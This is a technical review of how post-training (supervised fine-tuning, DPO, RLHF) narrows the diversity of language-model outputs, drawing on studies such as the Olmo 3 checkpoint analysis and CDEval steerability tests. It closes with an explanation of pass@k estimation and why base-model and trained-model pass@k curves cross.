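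The paper compared DPO with Soft Preference Learning on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. It prints two stories that the DPO model wrote when asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor, and in both the doctor is called Amelia. Raising the DPO model's sampling temperature to 1.4 increased variety but also produced strings that weren't words. Soft Preference Learning increased variety with much less damage, partly because it adjusts the probability of whole answers, whereas temperature flattens the choice of each token separately and lets small errors accumulate.

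### Whether the target itself is collapsed

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly from the same formula that even a perfect training algorithm would often produce mode collapse. It would converge on π*, and under common settings π* has nearly all its probability in one place. People often attribute mode collapse instead to a failure of the algorithm, which gets stuck on one kind of answer and never explores the rest.

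One such setting is a weak penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues give the example of β = 0.001, at which a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Another is equal rewards for all correct answers, which is normal in RLVR. Equal rewards preserve whatever imbalance the reference model had between correct answers. Suppose the reference model gives a common correct solution 30% of the time, a rare correct solution 0.1% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. With a reward of 1 for either solution, 0 for wrong answers, and β = 0.1, the optimum gives the common solution 99.66% of the time and the rare one 0.33%. The rare solution has become three times as likely, but the ratio between the two is still 300 to 1, and lowering β cannot change it.

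Their remedy, called MARA, adds just enough reward to good but unlikely answers to cancel this imbalance. For the earlier pair at 0.6 and 0.4, with equal rewards and β = 0.1, an extra 0.04 for the less likely answer would make the two equally probable. They report that MARA increased diversity without lowering quality in language models and in models that design molecules. They also reject the popular explanation that collapse comes from the direction of the KL divergence. According to that explanation, averaging the log ratio over the reference model's samples instead of the new model's should make training cover more of the possible answers. In their analysis, reversing the penalty this way changes the target distribution but does not guarantee that it is diverse.

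Researchers who accept the formula still disagree about what reduces diversity. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximizing average reward, and treats the penalty as a weak counterforce. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimum gives a nonzero probability to every answer the reference model could give.

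The last claim is true only if collapse means a probability of exactly zero. An answer with a probability of 0.00003 is still mathematically possible, but no user is likely to see it. As for the other two claims, the formula makes the reward term the more likely cause, because reducing the penalty makes the concentration worse. Slocum and colleagues' more specific complaint still holds, because a single coefficient controls both the spread of the answers and their closeness to the reference, so developers cannot increase the spread without also holding the model closer to the reference.

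These arguments all describe where training would end up if it had unlimited time and solved the objective exactly. Real training stops earlier and learns from a finite set of examples. The formula also takes the reference model as given, so it cannot account for diversity the model lost before preference training.

### Comparisons of real models

The best-known early evidence comes from *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an open base model, on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, then applied RLHF with a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. They set β to 0.05, so a reward gap of 0.2 between two summaries multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one over the other by about 55. They also tested models that other researchers had trained to follow instructions.

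"Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity" measured diversity by drawing sixteen outputs for each of 500 inputs and comparing them by word sequences, embeddings and entailment. RLHF produced substantially less diverse outputs for the same input than supervised fine-tuning alone. Across different inputs, diversity fell less, and only on some of the measures. However, the RLHF models coped better with unfamiliar inputs, such as news articles for a model trained on Reddit posts.

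Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with the supervised model it started from, which isolates the effect of RLHF but leaves out any narrowing during supervised fine-tuning. Other comparisons separate the training stages less cleanly. Murthy and colleagues compared five pairs of models, with one model in each pair having undergone preference training. The preference-trained models generally showed less diversity in their colour associations and in similarity judgements, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. But one pair compares the Llama 2 base model with its chat version, so the difference includes the effects of supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training. Another compares Mistral-Instruct with Zephyr, two models that different developers trained from the same base model.

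### The Olmo 3 study, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues could track diversity through all of post-training because the developers of Olmo 3 released a checkpoint after every stage. They measured thirteen 7-billion-parameter checkpoints. One is the base model. Six come from the Think and Instruct models, each measured after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. The other six are RL-Zero models, which the developers trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following or a general mixture.

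The fifteen tasks cover summarization, programming, mathematics, factual questions, instruction following, stories and contested questions of value. Karouzos and colleagues sampled sixteen answers per prompt and removed any written reasoning before comparing them. The table gives the average change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Training line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
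|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

Across the tasks, the average distance between two answers fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The effective number of different answers among sixteen fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8. The lost diversity included both errors and useful variety, in proportions that differ by task.

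Preference training was therefore a minor cause of narrowing in Think and a major one in Instruct. Think had already lost most of its diversity, which left DPO little to remove. Karouzos and colleagues give this as the explanation, but it can't be the whole one, because DPO also removed a smaller share of the diversity that remained, about 11% in Think compared with about 37% in Instruct. They suggest that a model learns less from a pair of answers under DPO when both are close to what it would say anyway, which is more likely once it has narrowed, but no experiment in the study tests this. The two lines also used different preference data, since Instruct's included conversations with several turns and pairs that a GPT model had judged.

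The averages combine very different results across tasks. On PRISM, a set of contested questions of value, Think lost 78% of the base model's diversity over supervised fine-tuning and the later stages. On three mathematics and programming tasks, DPO slightly increased Think's diversity. In Instruct, reinforcement learning removed only 5% of the base model's diversity on average, but 37% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

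The formula predicts that a model trained without a KL penalty will end up producing only the best answers. The RL-Zero models were trained without one, yet they kept almost all of the base model's diversity, probably because training had not changed them much. On GSM8K they solved 50% to 61% of the problems in one attempt, close to the base model's 56%, and their stories were no better than the base model's. There was little reason to expect a reward for correct programs to change how the model writes stories. This explanation is incomplete, because the code-trained model improved greatly on HumanEval without losing overall diversity there.

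Karouzos and colleagues suggest that dropping the KL penalty may help preserve diversity. They point to Think, which regained a little diversity during reinforcement learning without the penalty. But Instruct lost diversity under the same kind of reinforcement learning, and without a matching run that kept the penalty, it is hard to know whether dropping it made any difference.

Diversity of wording and diversity of meaning also changed differently outside the stories. Over post-training as a whole, expectation-adjusted distinct, which measures wording, stayed about level or rose while semantic diversity fell. At the reinforcement learning stage, expectation-adjusted distinct fell on nearly all tasks, even in Think, where semantic diversity rose.

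The Think models may also have lost diversity because they write out their reasoning before they answer, which could lead every attempt to the same conclusion. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by giving the models an empty reasoning section, so that they had to answer at once. Diversity did not recover substantially on any task, at any stage. The largest gains were 0.046 in the average distance between stories and 0.025 on an instruction-following test, where the gap to the base model was 0.153. Accuracy dropped by as much as 32 percentage points on geometry and programming problems.

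They conclude that training narrowed the model itself, so changing the format at the time of use can't undo it. The result supports this for final answers, but it doesn't show whether the reasoning that led to those answers also narrowed, because they discarded the reasoning before measuring. The developers also hadn't trained Think to answer this way, so the test may understate what a model trained to answer directly would do.

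### Data or method

Before the Olmo 3 study, researchers had attributed the loss of diversity to different training stages. Karouzos and colleagues cite work that found the steepest loss at DPO for stories, at the reward-based step for other creative tasks, and at supervised fine-tuning for reasoning. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes diversity in next-token predictions from diversity in complete outputs, and reports that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) credits Liu with tracing the collapse to preference training, although the single-cluster rate barely rose across Liu's checkpoints.

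These findings need not contradict one another. Think and Instruct went through the same three stages in the same order, but with different data. Think's supervised examples came from two teacher models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Imitation training can narrow a model without any preferences or rewards, because it trains the model to match its examples as closely as possible. If the examples resemble one another, the model's answers will too.

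The comparison still does not separate the effect of data from the effect of method, because Instruct's supervised fine-tuning began from the Think checkpoint, which had already narrowed. The −38 in the table therefore combines the effects of two rounds of supervised training, the second of which restored some diversity. Broader data may have caused that recovery, but any further training on different examples might also have restored some diversity.

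Both lines finished with similar levels of diversity, and Karouzos and colleagues infer that data determines when a model's diversity reaches its floor, but not how low that floor is. The lines' shared base model and first training stage weaken this conclusion too, because two such closely related lines are not enough to establish a floor.

Lanchantin and colleagues tested the role of data more directly by keeping the DPO loss and changing only how they chose the preference pairs. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random person's first name, birthplace and occupation, and it named the person Astrid more than 10% of the time. They then trained it with a reward of 1 for any answer in the correct format and 0 for anything else. Ordinary DPO, which paired a correctly formatted answer as preferred with an incorrectly formatted one as rejected, reduced diversity. Their version, DivPO, used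 an unusual answer as the preferred one and a common answer as the rejected one. When they sampled new answers throughout training, DivPO produced up to 45.6% more diverse attributes than DPO.

Ordinary DPO reduced diversity more than the formula predicts. All correctly formatted people had the same reward, so the exact optimum would have left Astrid's share among them unchanged. Training on a finite sample probably explains some of the loss, since it reinforces the names that happen to appear in the preferred answers. The loss was worse when the model kept generating new training examples, because these became less varied as its answers did. Part of the measured fall may also be an artefact, because Lanchantin and colleagues divide the number of different attributes by the number of correctly formatted answers, and better formatting alone lowers that ratio.

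A drop in diversity between two checkpoints shows when the model narrowed, but not why. The cause could be the training method, the examples, the strength of the penalty or the state of the model when that stage began. To separate these causes, a developer would have to rerun the stage, changing one and holding the rest fixed.

### Larger models can narrow more

If narrow training data reduces diversity, a model that learns its data more thoroughly should lose more diversity. Springer and colleagues reported results consistent with this in May 2026. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion), measuring diversity by the entropy of story attributes such as genre and location. Larger base models wrote more diverse stories than smaller ones, but after instruction tuning the larger models' stories were less diverse.

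NoveltyBench found a similar trend but had no base models for comparison. The new result makes it hard to argue that large models are inherently less varied. The reversal mostly persisted when Springer and colleagues prompted for variety, although Llama's diversity stayed roughly constant across model sizes when the models wrote several stories in one context.

They also trained their own models to look for the reason. Models that fitted the supervised examples more closely produced less diverse stories, and adding more examples reduced diversity further. Larger models fit this narrow data better, so they would lose more diversity. On this account, extra capacity helps a base model capture the variety of web text, but makes its output more uniform after fine-tuning.

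An experiment by Springer and colleagues shows that supervised data can reduce a model's diversity on its own. They added short descriptions of topic and content to documents during pretraining. During fine-tuning, they let the model learn to write responses that fit a description, but not which descriptions were common in the new data. At 2.5 billion parameters, this closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity between the tuned and base models. The experiment can't show how much of the trend in the released Qwen and Llama models came from supervised data, because their developers also used preference training.

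Researchers can occasionally trace a repeated output to particular documents. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring story about a lighthouse and a character named Elias to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

### A taste for typical text

Preference data can also be narrow because of the taste of the people who supply it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a finding by Zhang and others (a different group from the NoveltyBench team) that annotators tend to favour text to which a base model assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Researchers call this typicality bias.

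Raters' bias towards familiar answers matters because it adds to the reference model's existing preference for typical ones. Suppose the reference model gives two equally good answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Equal rewards would preserve that ratio. If the bias leads 55% of raters to choose the more likely answer, the reward gap is only 0.2, but at β = 0.1 the optimal probabilities become about 0.92 and 0.08.

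More data would not remove this bias, because random errors in raters' judgements tend to average out but a shared taste doesn't. Even a reward model that predicted people's choices perfectly would reproduce the bias in full. Replacing human raters with the model's own judgements would not change the formula either, since it applies to rewards from any source.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes verbalized sampling, a prompting method that tries to get more varied output without retraining. The user asks the model for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke, and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The method depends on the tuned model still being able to produce less typical jokes, as leading models could when the NoveltyBench researchers showed them their own earlier answers.

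Developers can also change the reward. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model that had already been post-trained, to give different answers when told it was playing role 1, role 2 and so on. An answer earned a diversity bonus only if it also met a quality threshold. When asked a hundred times to name a shade of blue, the model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 before this training. Part of the gain came from the different role numbers in the prompts, so it does not by itself show how much variety returned to the model's ordinary answers.

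Not every tuned model has too little variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares the spread of a model's outputs with that of the data it is supposed to imitate, and finds that outputs can be too diverse by that standard, depending on the model and the dataset. A tuned model can therefore be less diverse than its base model and still be diverse enough for the task.

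## Whether lost diversity was error or useful variety

Suppose a user asks a base model sixteen times how to cut a heating bill. Ten answers are sensible and suggest five different ways to do it. The other six wander off topic or contradict themselves. After post-training, all sixteen answers recommend turning down the thermostat. Every diversity measure falls, but the drop combines the removal of bad answers with the loss of useful suggestions.

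Training removed six bad answers, as intended. Four sensible measures that a user might have wanted also stopped appearing, though the model may still recommend one of them, insulation, when the user asks for something other than the thermostat. A fall in diversity can therefore mean that errors disappeared, that acceptable alternatives disappeared, or that the default answer changed while the alternatives stayed available on request. All three can happen in the same model, so researchers need to find out how much each contributed.

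Testers can check whether the lost diversity was error by marking each answer as acceptable or not, then measuring diversity among only the acceptable answers before and after alignment training. If errors explain the whole fall in diversity, this measure should not change. To find out whether the model can still produce an alternative that no longer appears, the tester has to ask for it.

### Diversity among correct answers

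Karouzos and colleagues ran the first test on the Olmo 3 checkpoints, using six tasks with checkable answers. For each problem, they computed the average embedding distance among all sixteen answers, then among only the correct ones.

The two figures are related in a simple way. If a share c of the answers is correct, the average distance over all pairs is approximately

D(all) = c² D(correct) + 2c(1 − c) D(mixed) + (1 − c)² D(wrong)

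where "mixed" pairs contain one correct and one wrong answer. On GSM8K, 52% of the base model's samples were correct, so only about 27% of pairs compared two correct answers. For the finished Think model, with 93% correct, the figure was about 86%. Better accuracy alone therefore changes D(all), even if correct answers remain as varied as before. On GSM8K this effect would have lowered the distance from 0.172 to roughly 0.14. (The calculation treats all problems as equally hard.) Think's actual distance was 0.051, so its correct answers must have become more alike too.

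The table compares the base model with the finished Instruct model. The last two columns give the share of the total fall in diversity that remains when only correct answers are counted. One column gives the figure Karouzos and his co-authors report, and the other gives the ratio of the two falls in the table.

| Task | Base: all / correct | Instruct: all / correct | Reported share | Ratio of the falls |
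|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 / 0.333 | 0.154 / 0.155 | 83% | 91% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 / 0.119 | 0.057 / 0.057 | 57–64% | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 / 0.135 | 0.078 / 0.074 | 57–64% | 65% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 / 0.145 | 0.101 / 0.087 | 57–64% | 60% |
| MBPP | 0.291 / 0.196 | 0.069 / 0.058 | 38% | 62% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 / 0.123 | 0.093 / 0.091 | Under 10% | 10% |

The two columns don't match, and they differ most on MBPP, where the averages imply that 62% of the fall persisted among correct programs and 38% was due to errors. The reported 38% might therefore be the share due to errors, mislabeled, although a different way of averaging over models could also explain it. The safer finding is that both columns rank IFEval highest and HumanEval lowest.

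IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as a limit on length. The base model followed them in 45% of its samples, and those samples were nearly as varied as the rest, so removing the failures could have reduced diversity only slightly. On HumanEval, most of the base model's programs failed, and they failed in many different ways, while the few correct ones already resembled one another. Almost all the diversity that training removed on HumanEval was among incorrect programs.

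IFEval's checker tests only the stated constraint, so a rambling answer of the right length passes. Some of the base model's "correct" variety is therefore probably bad writing that obeys the rule, and the IFEval figure is not a measure of how much useful variety training destroyed. Any split between correct and incorrect answers depends on how well the checker defines correctness.

The HumanEval figure has a different weakness, which is that its averages cover different problems for each checkpoint. The measure needs at least two correct programs per problem, and the base model produced them mainly on problems that are easy for it, while Instruct produced them on nearly all. Averaging only over problems that both checkpoints solved at least twice would be fairer. Still, a comparison of the programs' syntax trees also suggests that little diversity was lost, since the average distance between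 correct HumanEval programs was 0.590 for the base model, 0.593 for Instruct and 0.531 for Think.

On GSM8K, the models' correct answers became less varied, but the share of problems they could solve did not noticeably fall. Pass@16 was between 94% and 97% for all thirteen checkpoints. The base model had an effective number of 1.7 different solutions per problem among about 8.5 correct answers, while Think and Instruct had between 1.3 and 1.6 among many more correct answers. An effective number tends to rise with the number of answers, so this comparison probably understates the loss of variety.

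It is debatable whether losing these extra solutions matters. Karouzos and colleagues argue that the solutions make repeated sampling more useful, and point to majority voting over the sixteen answers. Voting raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.0% to 80.4% but Think's by only 0.4 points, though Think had little room to improve. MATH-Algebra allows a better comparison, because Think without its reasoning and an RL-Zero model trained on mathematics both had an accuracy of about 49% before voting. Voting added 7 points for Think and 15 for the RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were about twice as diverse.

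Even so, diversity among correct answers is unlikely to be the direct cause. All correct solutions to an algebra problem count as votes for the same answer, whatever their method. Voting helps when the wrong answers are scattered, so that no single one gets many votes. A model with varied correct solutions may well have scattered errors too, but then voting helps because the errors vary. Varied errors can therefore have some value when a procedure combines many answers, even if they look worthless when each answer is judged alone.

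Splitting lost diversity into error and useful variety requires a verdict on every sample. Like pass@k, the split is therefore label-free only in the weaker sense, when developers apply it to a task other than the one they trained on. For stories or contested questions, they would have to rely on a judge model's quality threshold, so the estimate of what was lost would depend on the judge.

### The case that little was lost

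Some researchers deny that post-training removes much useful variety. Karouzos and colleagues cite Shypula and colleagues' 2025 paper *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, which reports that the high-quality outputs of preference-tuned models are more diverse. This seems to contradict the Olmo 3 results, where correct answers became more alike on all six tasks.

The conflict may depend on how one measures diversity. Suppose a base model gives four acceptable answers in sixteen samples, all different, while a tuned model gives sixteen acceptable answers of only six kinds. The base model is more diverse if one measures how often two acceptable answers differ. But the tuned model gives a user more different acceptable answers in sixteen samples, six instead of four.

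The same reversal appears in the Olmo 3 data if each pair of answers is scored as the distance between them when both are correct and as zero otherwise. On HumanEval, Instruct would score about 0.06, while the base model would score around 0.02 even under assumptions that favor it. On GSM8K, the base model would score somewhere between 0.04 and 0.07 and Think between 0.04 and 0.05, depending on how the base model's successes are spread over the problems, so neither clearly scores higher.

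The right count depends on who has to discard the failures. The tuned model is better for someone who reads every answer. A developer with an automatic checker that uses little compute can draw many more samples from the base model and keep the good ones. Diversity among acceptable answers is the better measure for detecting a change in the distribution, because a count per sixteen samples can rise from improved accuracy alone, even as acceptable alternatives become rarer.

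An older defence of aligned models, made in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024), is that they gather the base model's content into longer answers. In the heating example, a base model might mention one measure per answer, and an aligned model might list all five every time. Diversity across the aligned model's samples would be close to zero, although no measure had disappeared. Average embedding distance cannot distinguish this model from one that always recommends only the thermostat.

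The natural test is to pool all the samples from each checkpoint and list the different points or views they contain. If the lists match, the content has moved into single answers rather than been lost. This is plausible for advice and contested questions, where one answer can present several positions. It is much less plausible for stories, since a story about a lighthouse does not contain the story about a bank robbery that the base model might have written instead. Such a move also does not explain why correct solutions to a mathematics problem became more alike. Karouzos and colleagues accept that quality control explains part of the fall in diversity and conclude that how much it explains depends on the task. They also concede that their measures cannot show which perspectives disappeared.

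### Too diverse compared with what?

Even a loss of acceptable alternatives need not be a defect if the model had too much variety to begin with. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, from September 2026, offers a way to check this when there is a target distribution, such as the answers of a human population. It starts from the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide:

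C(p) = Σ p(y)²

For longer texts, the measure is the average similarity of two answers rather than whether they match exactly. The collision ratio R is the model's collision probability divided by the target's. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as the target, and a ratio below 1 means the model is over-dispersed, or more varied than the target.

For example, if 80% of people give answer A and 20% give answer B, their collision probability is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. A model that splits 95 to 5 has a collision probability 1.33 times as high, so it is too narrow. A model that splits evenly has one only 0.74 times as high, so it is too diverse, even though an ordinary diversity score would rank it highest.

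Imitation training can miss in either direction. Let b be the difference between the average fitted model and the target p, and let V be the variance of the fitted probabilities across repeated training runs. Then the expected ratio is

E[R] = 1 + (V + ‖b‖² + 2p·b) / C(p)

V and ‖b‖² can only raise the ratio. The last term, 2p·b, is negative when the model gives too little probability to the target's common answers, and it can outweigh the others. In the even-split example, b is (−0.3, 0.3), so ‖b‖² is 0.18 and 2p·b is −0.36. With no variance between runs, the ratio is 1 − 0.18/0.68, or 0.74 as before.

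The errors should shrink as the model learns the target. The collision probabilities of the model and the target can't differ by more than the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model, so a perfect imitator must have the right diversity. But the guarantee is weak for very varied targets. If people choose evenly among twenty answers, the bound still allows a model with a KL divergence of only 0.01 to have as few as seven effective answers.

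The researchers tested four small instruction-tuned models against human data. On three large surveys, three of the four initially gave less varied answers than people did, with median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, where 1 would match human variety. On CodeNet, a collection of human solutions to programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model wrote more varied programs than people did. Further supervised fine-tuning on human responses moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides.

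This weakens the assumption that any fall from the base model's diversity is a loss. Perhaps the base version of Olmo 3 was too diverse on some tasks, in which case part of the narrowing among its correct answers was a correction. But the evidence does not show that preference training leaves models too diverse. The models that were too diverse on CodeNet were already that way before the fine-tuning the researchers studied. Supervised fine-tuning also trains a model to match a target, whereas preference training is designed to move it away from the reference model.

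A ratio of 1 also does not show that a model gives the right answers. If people split 80 to 20 in favour of A and the model splits 80 to 20 in favour of B, the ratio is still 1.

### A new default or a lost ability

All the tests so far use prompts that don't ask for any particular kind of answer, so they measure a model's default tendencies. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes default collapse, where these default answers concentrate on one perspective, from a loss of steerability, where the model can no longer adopt another perspective even when the prompt asks for it. A collapsed default may be harmless or even intended. For example, an assistant can suggest recipes with meat by default and still serve vegans well if it changes its suggestions when they say they are vegan.

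They studied the difference with CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question offers two reasonable actions, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it open, that express opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions. For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end, for a total of twelve runs per model and method. They trained on 1,417 questions and tested on the other 1,536, which included all the questions about work and family.

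Each checkpoint answered the questions under three kinds of prompt. A neutral prompt showed the model's default choice. A steering prompt described one perspective and told the model to answer accordingly, and a question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instruction in both directions. A recognition prompt asked which of the two actions expressed a given perspective. The recognition prompt helps distinguish a model that cannot tell what the other side would choose from one that can tell but does not follow the steering prompt.

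The table gives the results for Llama-3.1 after supervised fine-tuning towards one side, averaged over the twelve runs. The last row shows the same models after a further round of training on recognition questions alone.

| Stage | Default on the trained side | Steerable both ways | Recognized both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After one-sided training | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
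| After recognition training | 90% | 95% | 94% |

One-sided training changed the models' default and also made them hard to steer. Even when told explicitly to answer from the other side, they almost always picked the trained side's action. The effect was about as strong on work and family questions, which the models had never seen in training. A small number of updates on recognition questions then restored most of the steerability and mostly left the new default in place. So few updates are unlikely to have taught the opposing perspective from scratch, which suggests that one-sided training had probably made it inaccessible without erasing it. However, the recognition and steering prompts use similar wording, so some of the recovery may be transfer between two nearly identical tasks.

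The loss was much smaller when the models wrote free-form answers. A judge model rated these answers from 1 to 7, where 7 meant full agreement with the requested perspective and 4 meant balance. The average score for requests to take the side that training opposed fell from 6.28 to 5.12. At one late checkpoint, the models picked the trained side's action on almost every multiple-choice question, whatever the instruction, but their written answers still leaned towards the requested side. With multiple-choice questions alone, the other perspective would have seemed nearly gone.

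Dierking and colleagues chose an extreme setting to isolate the effect. Real post-training rarely targets a single value with perfectly consistent labels. They also trained each configuration only once. In some models, training reduced the probability assigned to the two answer letters, which makes the multiple-choice scores harder to trust. But steerability was still at most 0.9% in the six runs where the letters kept at least 80% of the probability. Steerability fell less on political survey questions, from 46% to 31%, partly because the starting model was already hard to steer.

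Their DPO runs on GPT-4.1 mini give the best reason for a second test. DPO produced a nearly complete default collapse at every strength of the KL penalty they tried, but steerability stayed above 80% with the strongest penalty (a coefficient of 2) and fell below 25% with the weakest (0.05). Someone who sampled these two models with neutral prompts would have seen almost the same collapse in both and missed that the first still served users with other views while the second mostly did not.

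A before-and-after comparison should therefore include a second set of samples in which the prompt asks for an answer from a named perspective, as in the CDEval experiment, or just for a different answer. Naming a perspective gives a clearer result, but the tester must already know which perspectives might be missing. A general request for a different answer does not require that knowledge, but a model can satisfy it with superficial changes.

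General requests largely closed the gap to people on NoveltyBench, but not the gap to base models in the stories that Springer and colleagues studied. So asking recovers some of the missing variety but not all of it, at least with those prompts. The test also requires an earlier checkpoint that can follow the request. A base model that ignores an instruction to take another view may still express many other views in its ordinary samples, so an instruction-tuned checkpoint is usually the better baseline.

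## How pass@k curves work and why they cross

Diversity measures compare a model's answers with one another. Pass@k compares them with a key, so it can show whether a narrower range of answers has cost the model any solutions. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The score on a test set is the average over its problems, and researchers usually plot it against k. The curve starts at the model's ordinary accuracy at k = 1 and rises towards the share of problems on which p is above zero as k grows. Many researchers therefore read its height at large k as the limit of what a model can solve. *AGPO* (2026), for example, prefers this measure to majority voting for this purpose because a vote can discard a correct answer that the model produced.

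Small success probabilities matter much more to pass@k at large k than to single-sample accuracy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming. The paper includes three HumanEval problems that Codex solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per sample. A hundred attempts at each would almost certainly solve the first two and would have a 39% chance of solving the third. Across the full set, Codex solved 28.8% of problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred samples each.

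### Estimating the score from samples

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw k answers per problem and count the problems with at least one correct answer. Chen and colleagues found this too noisy. They instead draw a larger number of answers, n, count the correct ones, c, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain only wrong ones. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 3, there are 120 possible groups, of which 56 contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120 = 0.533. Each group is a fair draw of k attempts, which is why the estimate is correct on average.

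Chen and colleagues show that estimating p as c/n and putting it into the formula for pass@k gives a result that is too low on average, and that some of the error remains even when n is more than five times k. In this example, that shortcut gives 0.488.

The better estimator still becomes noisy as k approaches n. When k equals n, there is only one group of k samples, so the estimate for each problem is either 0 or 1. Suppose a model has p = 0.01 on each of 30 problems, which makes the true pass@100 about 63%. The standard error of the measured score is about 9 percentage points with 100 samples per problem and about 2 with 1,000. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the best-known comparison of base and RL-trained models at large k, sets n equal to the largest k on each plot, so the last point on each curve uses only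 one group per problem.

Large values of k also take a lot of compute. For AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, Yue and colleagues drew 1,024 answers per problem and allowed each to run to 16,384 tokens, which could take about 500 million tokens for each checkpoint. Even if all 1,024 answers to a problem are wrong, the model may still be able to solve it. If each attempt had a 0.3% chance of being correct, all 1,024 would still fail about 5% of the time.

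### The crossing

In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves the first with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.02. After training, these probabilities become 0.9 and 0. The last column of the table uses 0.001 instead of 0 for the second problem.

| k | Base model | Trained model, second problem at 0 | Trained model, second problem at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.450 | 0.451 |
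| 6 | 0.498 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| 7 | 0.525 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| 64 | 0.863 | 0.500 | 0.531 |
| 256 | 0.997 | 0.500 | 0.613 |
| 4,096 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.992 |

The trained model leads at first because it solves the first problem more reliably. That advantage soon shrinks, since the base model solves the same problem 88% of the time when given six attempts. After that, the gap between the models depends mostly on the second problem, and the curves cross between k = 6 and k = 7. By k = 256 the base model scores 0.997 and the trained model 0.5.

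If the trained model's chance of solving the second problem is 0.001 per attempt, the curves cross at the same point, but the trained model later catches up. It solves the second problem 23% of the time at k = 256 and 98% at k = 4,096. A tester who saw no correct answer in 256 attempts might conclude that training had put the problem out of reach, so any claim that a problem is unreachable should state the k it applies to. An even chance of success takes about 0.69/p attempts, which is roughly 34 for the base model and 690 for the trained one, so in this case training multiplied the attempts needed for the second problem by twenty.

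A language model rarely gives a token a probability of exactly zero, but top-p sampling sets some probabilities to zero. If a solution depends on a token that top-p excludes, no number of attempts will produce it, even though the model gives the solution a positive probability. Yue and colleagues sampled with a top-p of 0.95, so some solutions may have been missing because of that setting.

### Polarization across problems

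Two models can have the same accuracy and very different pass@k. If one model solves each of ten problems with probability 0.5, its pass@10 is 0.999. If another always solves five of them and never solves the other five, its pass@10 is 0.5. The second model scores lower because raising a problem's probability from 0.5 to 1 adds only about 0.001 to pass@10 on that problem, which is far too little to offset the loss of about 0.999 on each problem whose probability drops to 0.

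Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, turned this into a general bound. If m is the average failure rate over the problems and V is the variance of their success probabilities, then for k of 2 or more

pass@k ≤ 1 − (m² + V)^(k/2)

The two sides are equal at k = 2. For larger k, the bound is only an upper limit, often well above the true value. For the model that always solves five problems and never solves the rest, the bound at k = 10 is 0.97, but the true value is 0.5.

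Greater variance in success probability across problems lowers the ceiling on pass@k but does not always lower pass@k itself. If a model has a success probability of 0 on four of twenty problems and 0.5 on the other sixteen, the average is 0.4, the variance is 0.04 and pass@10 is about 0.80. If the probability is instead 1 on five problems and 0.2 on fifteen, the average is the same and the variance is three times as large, yet pass@10 is 0.92. At large k, pass@k depends mostly on how many problems have probabilities near zero.

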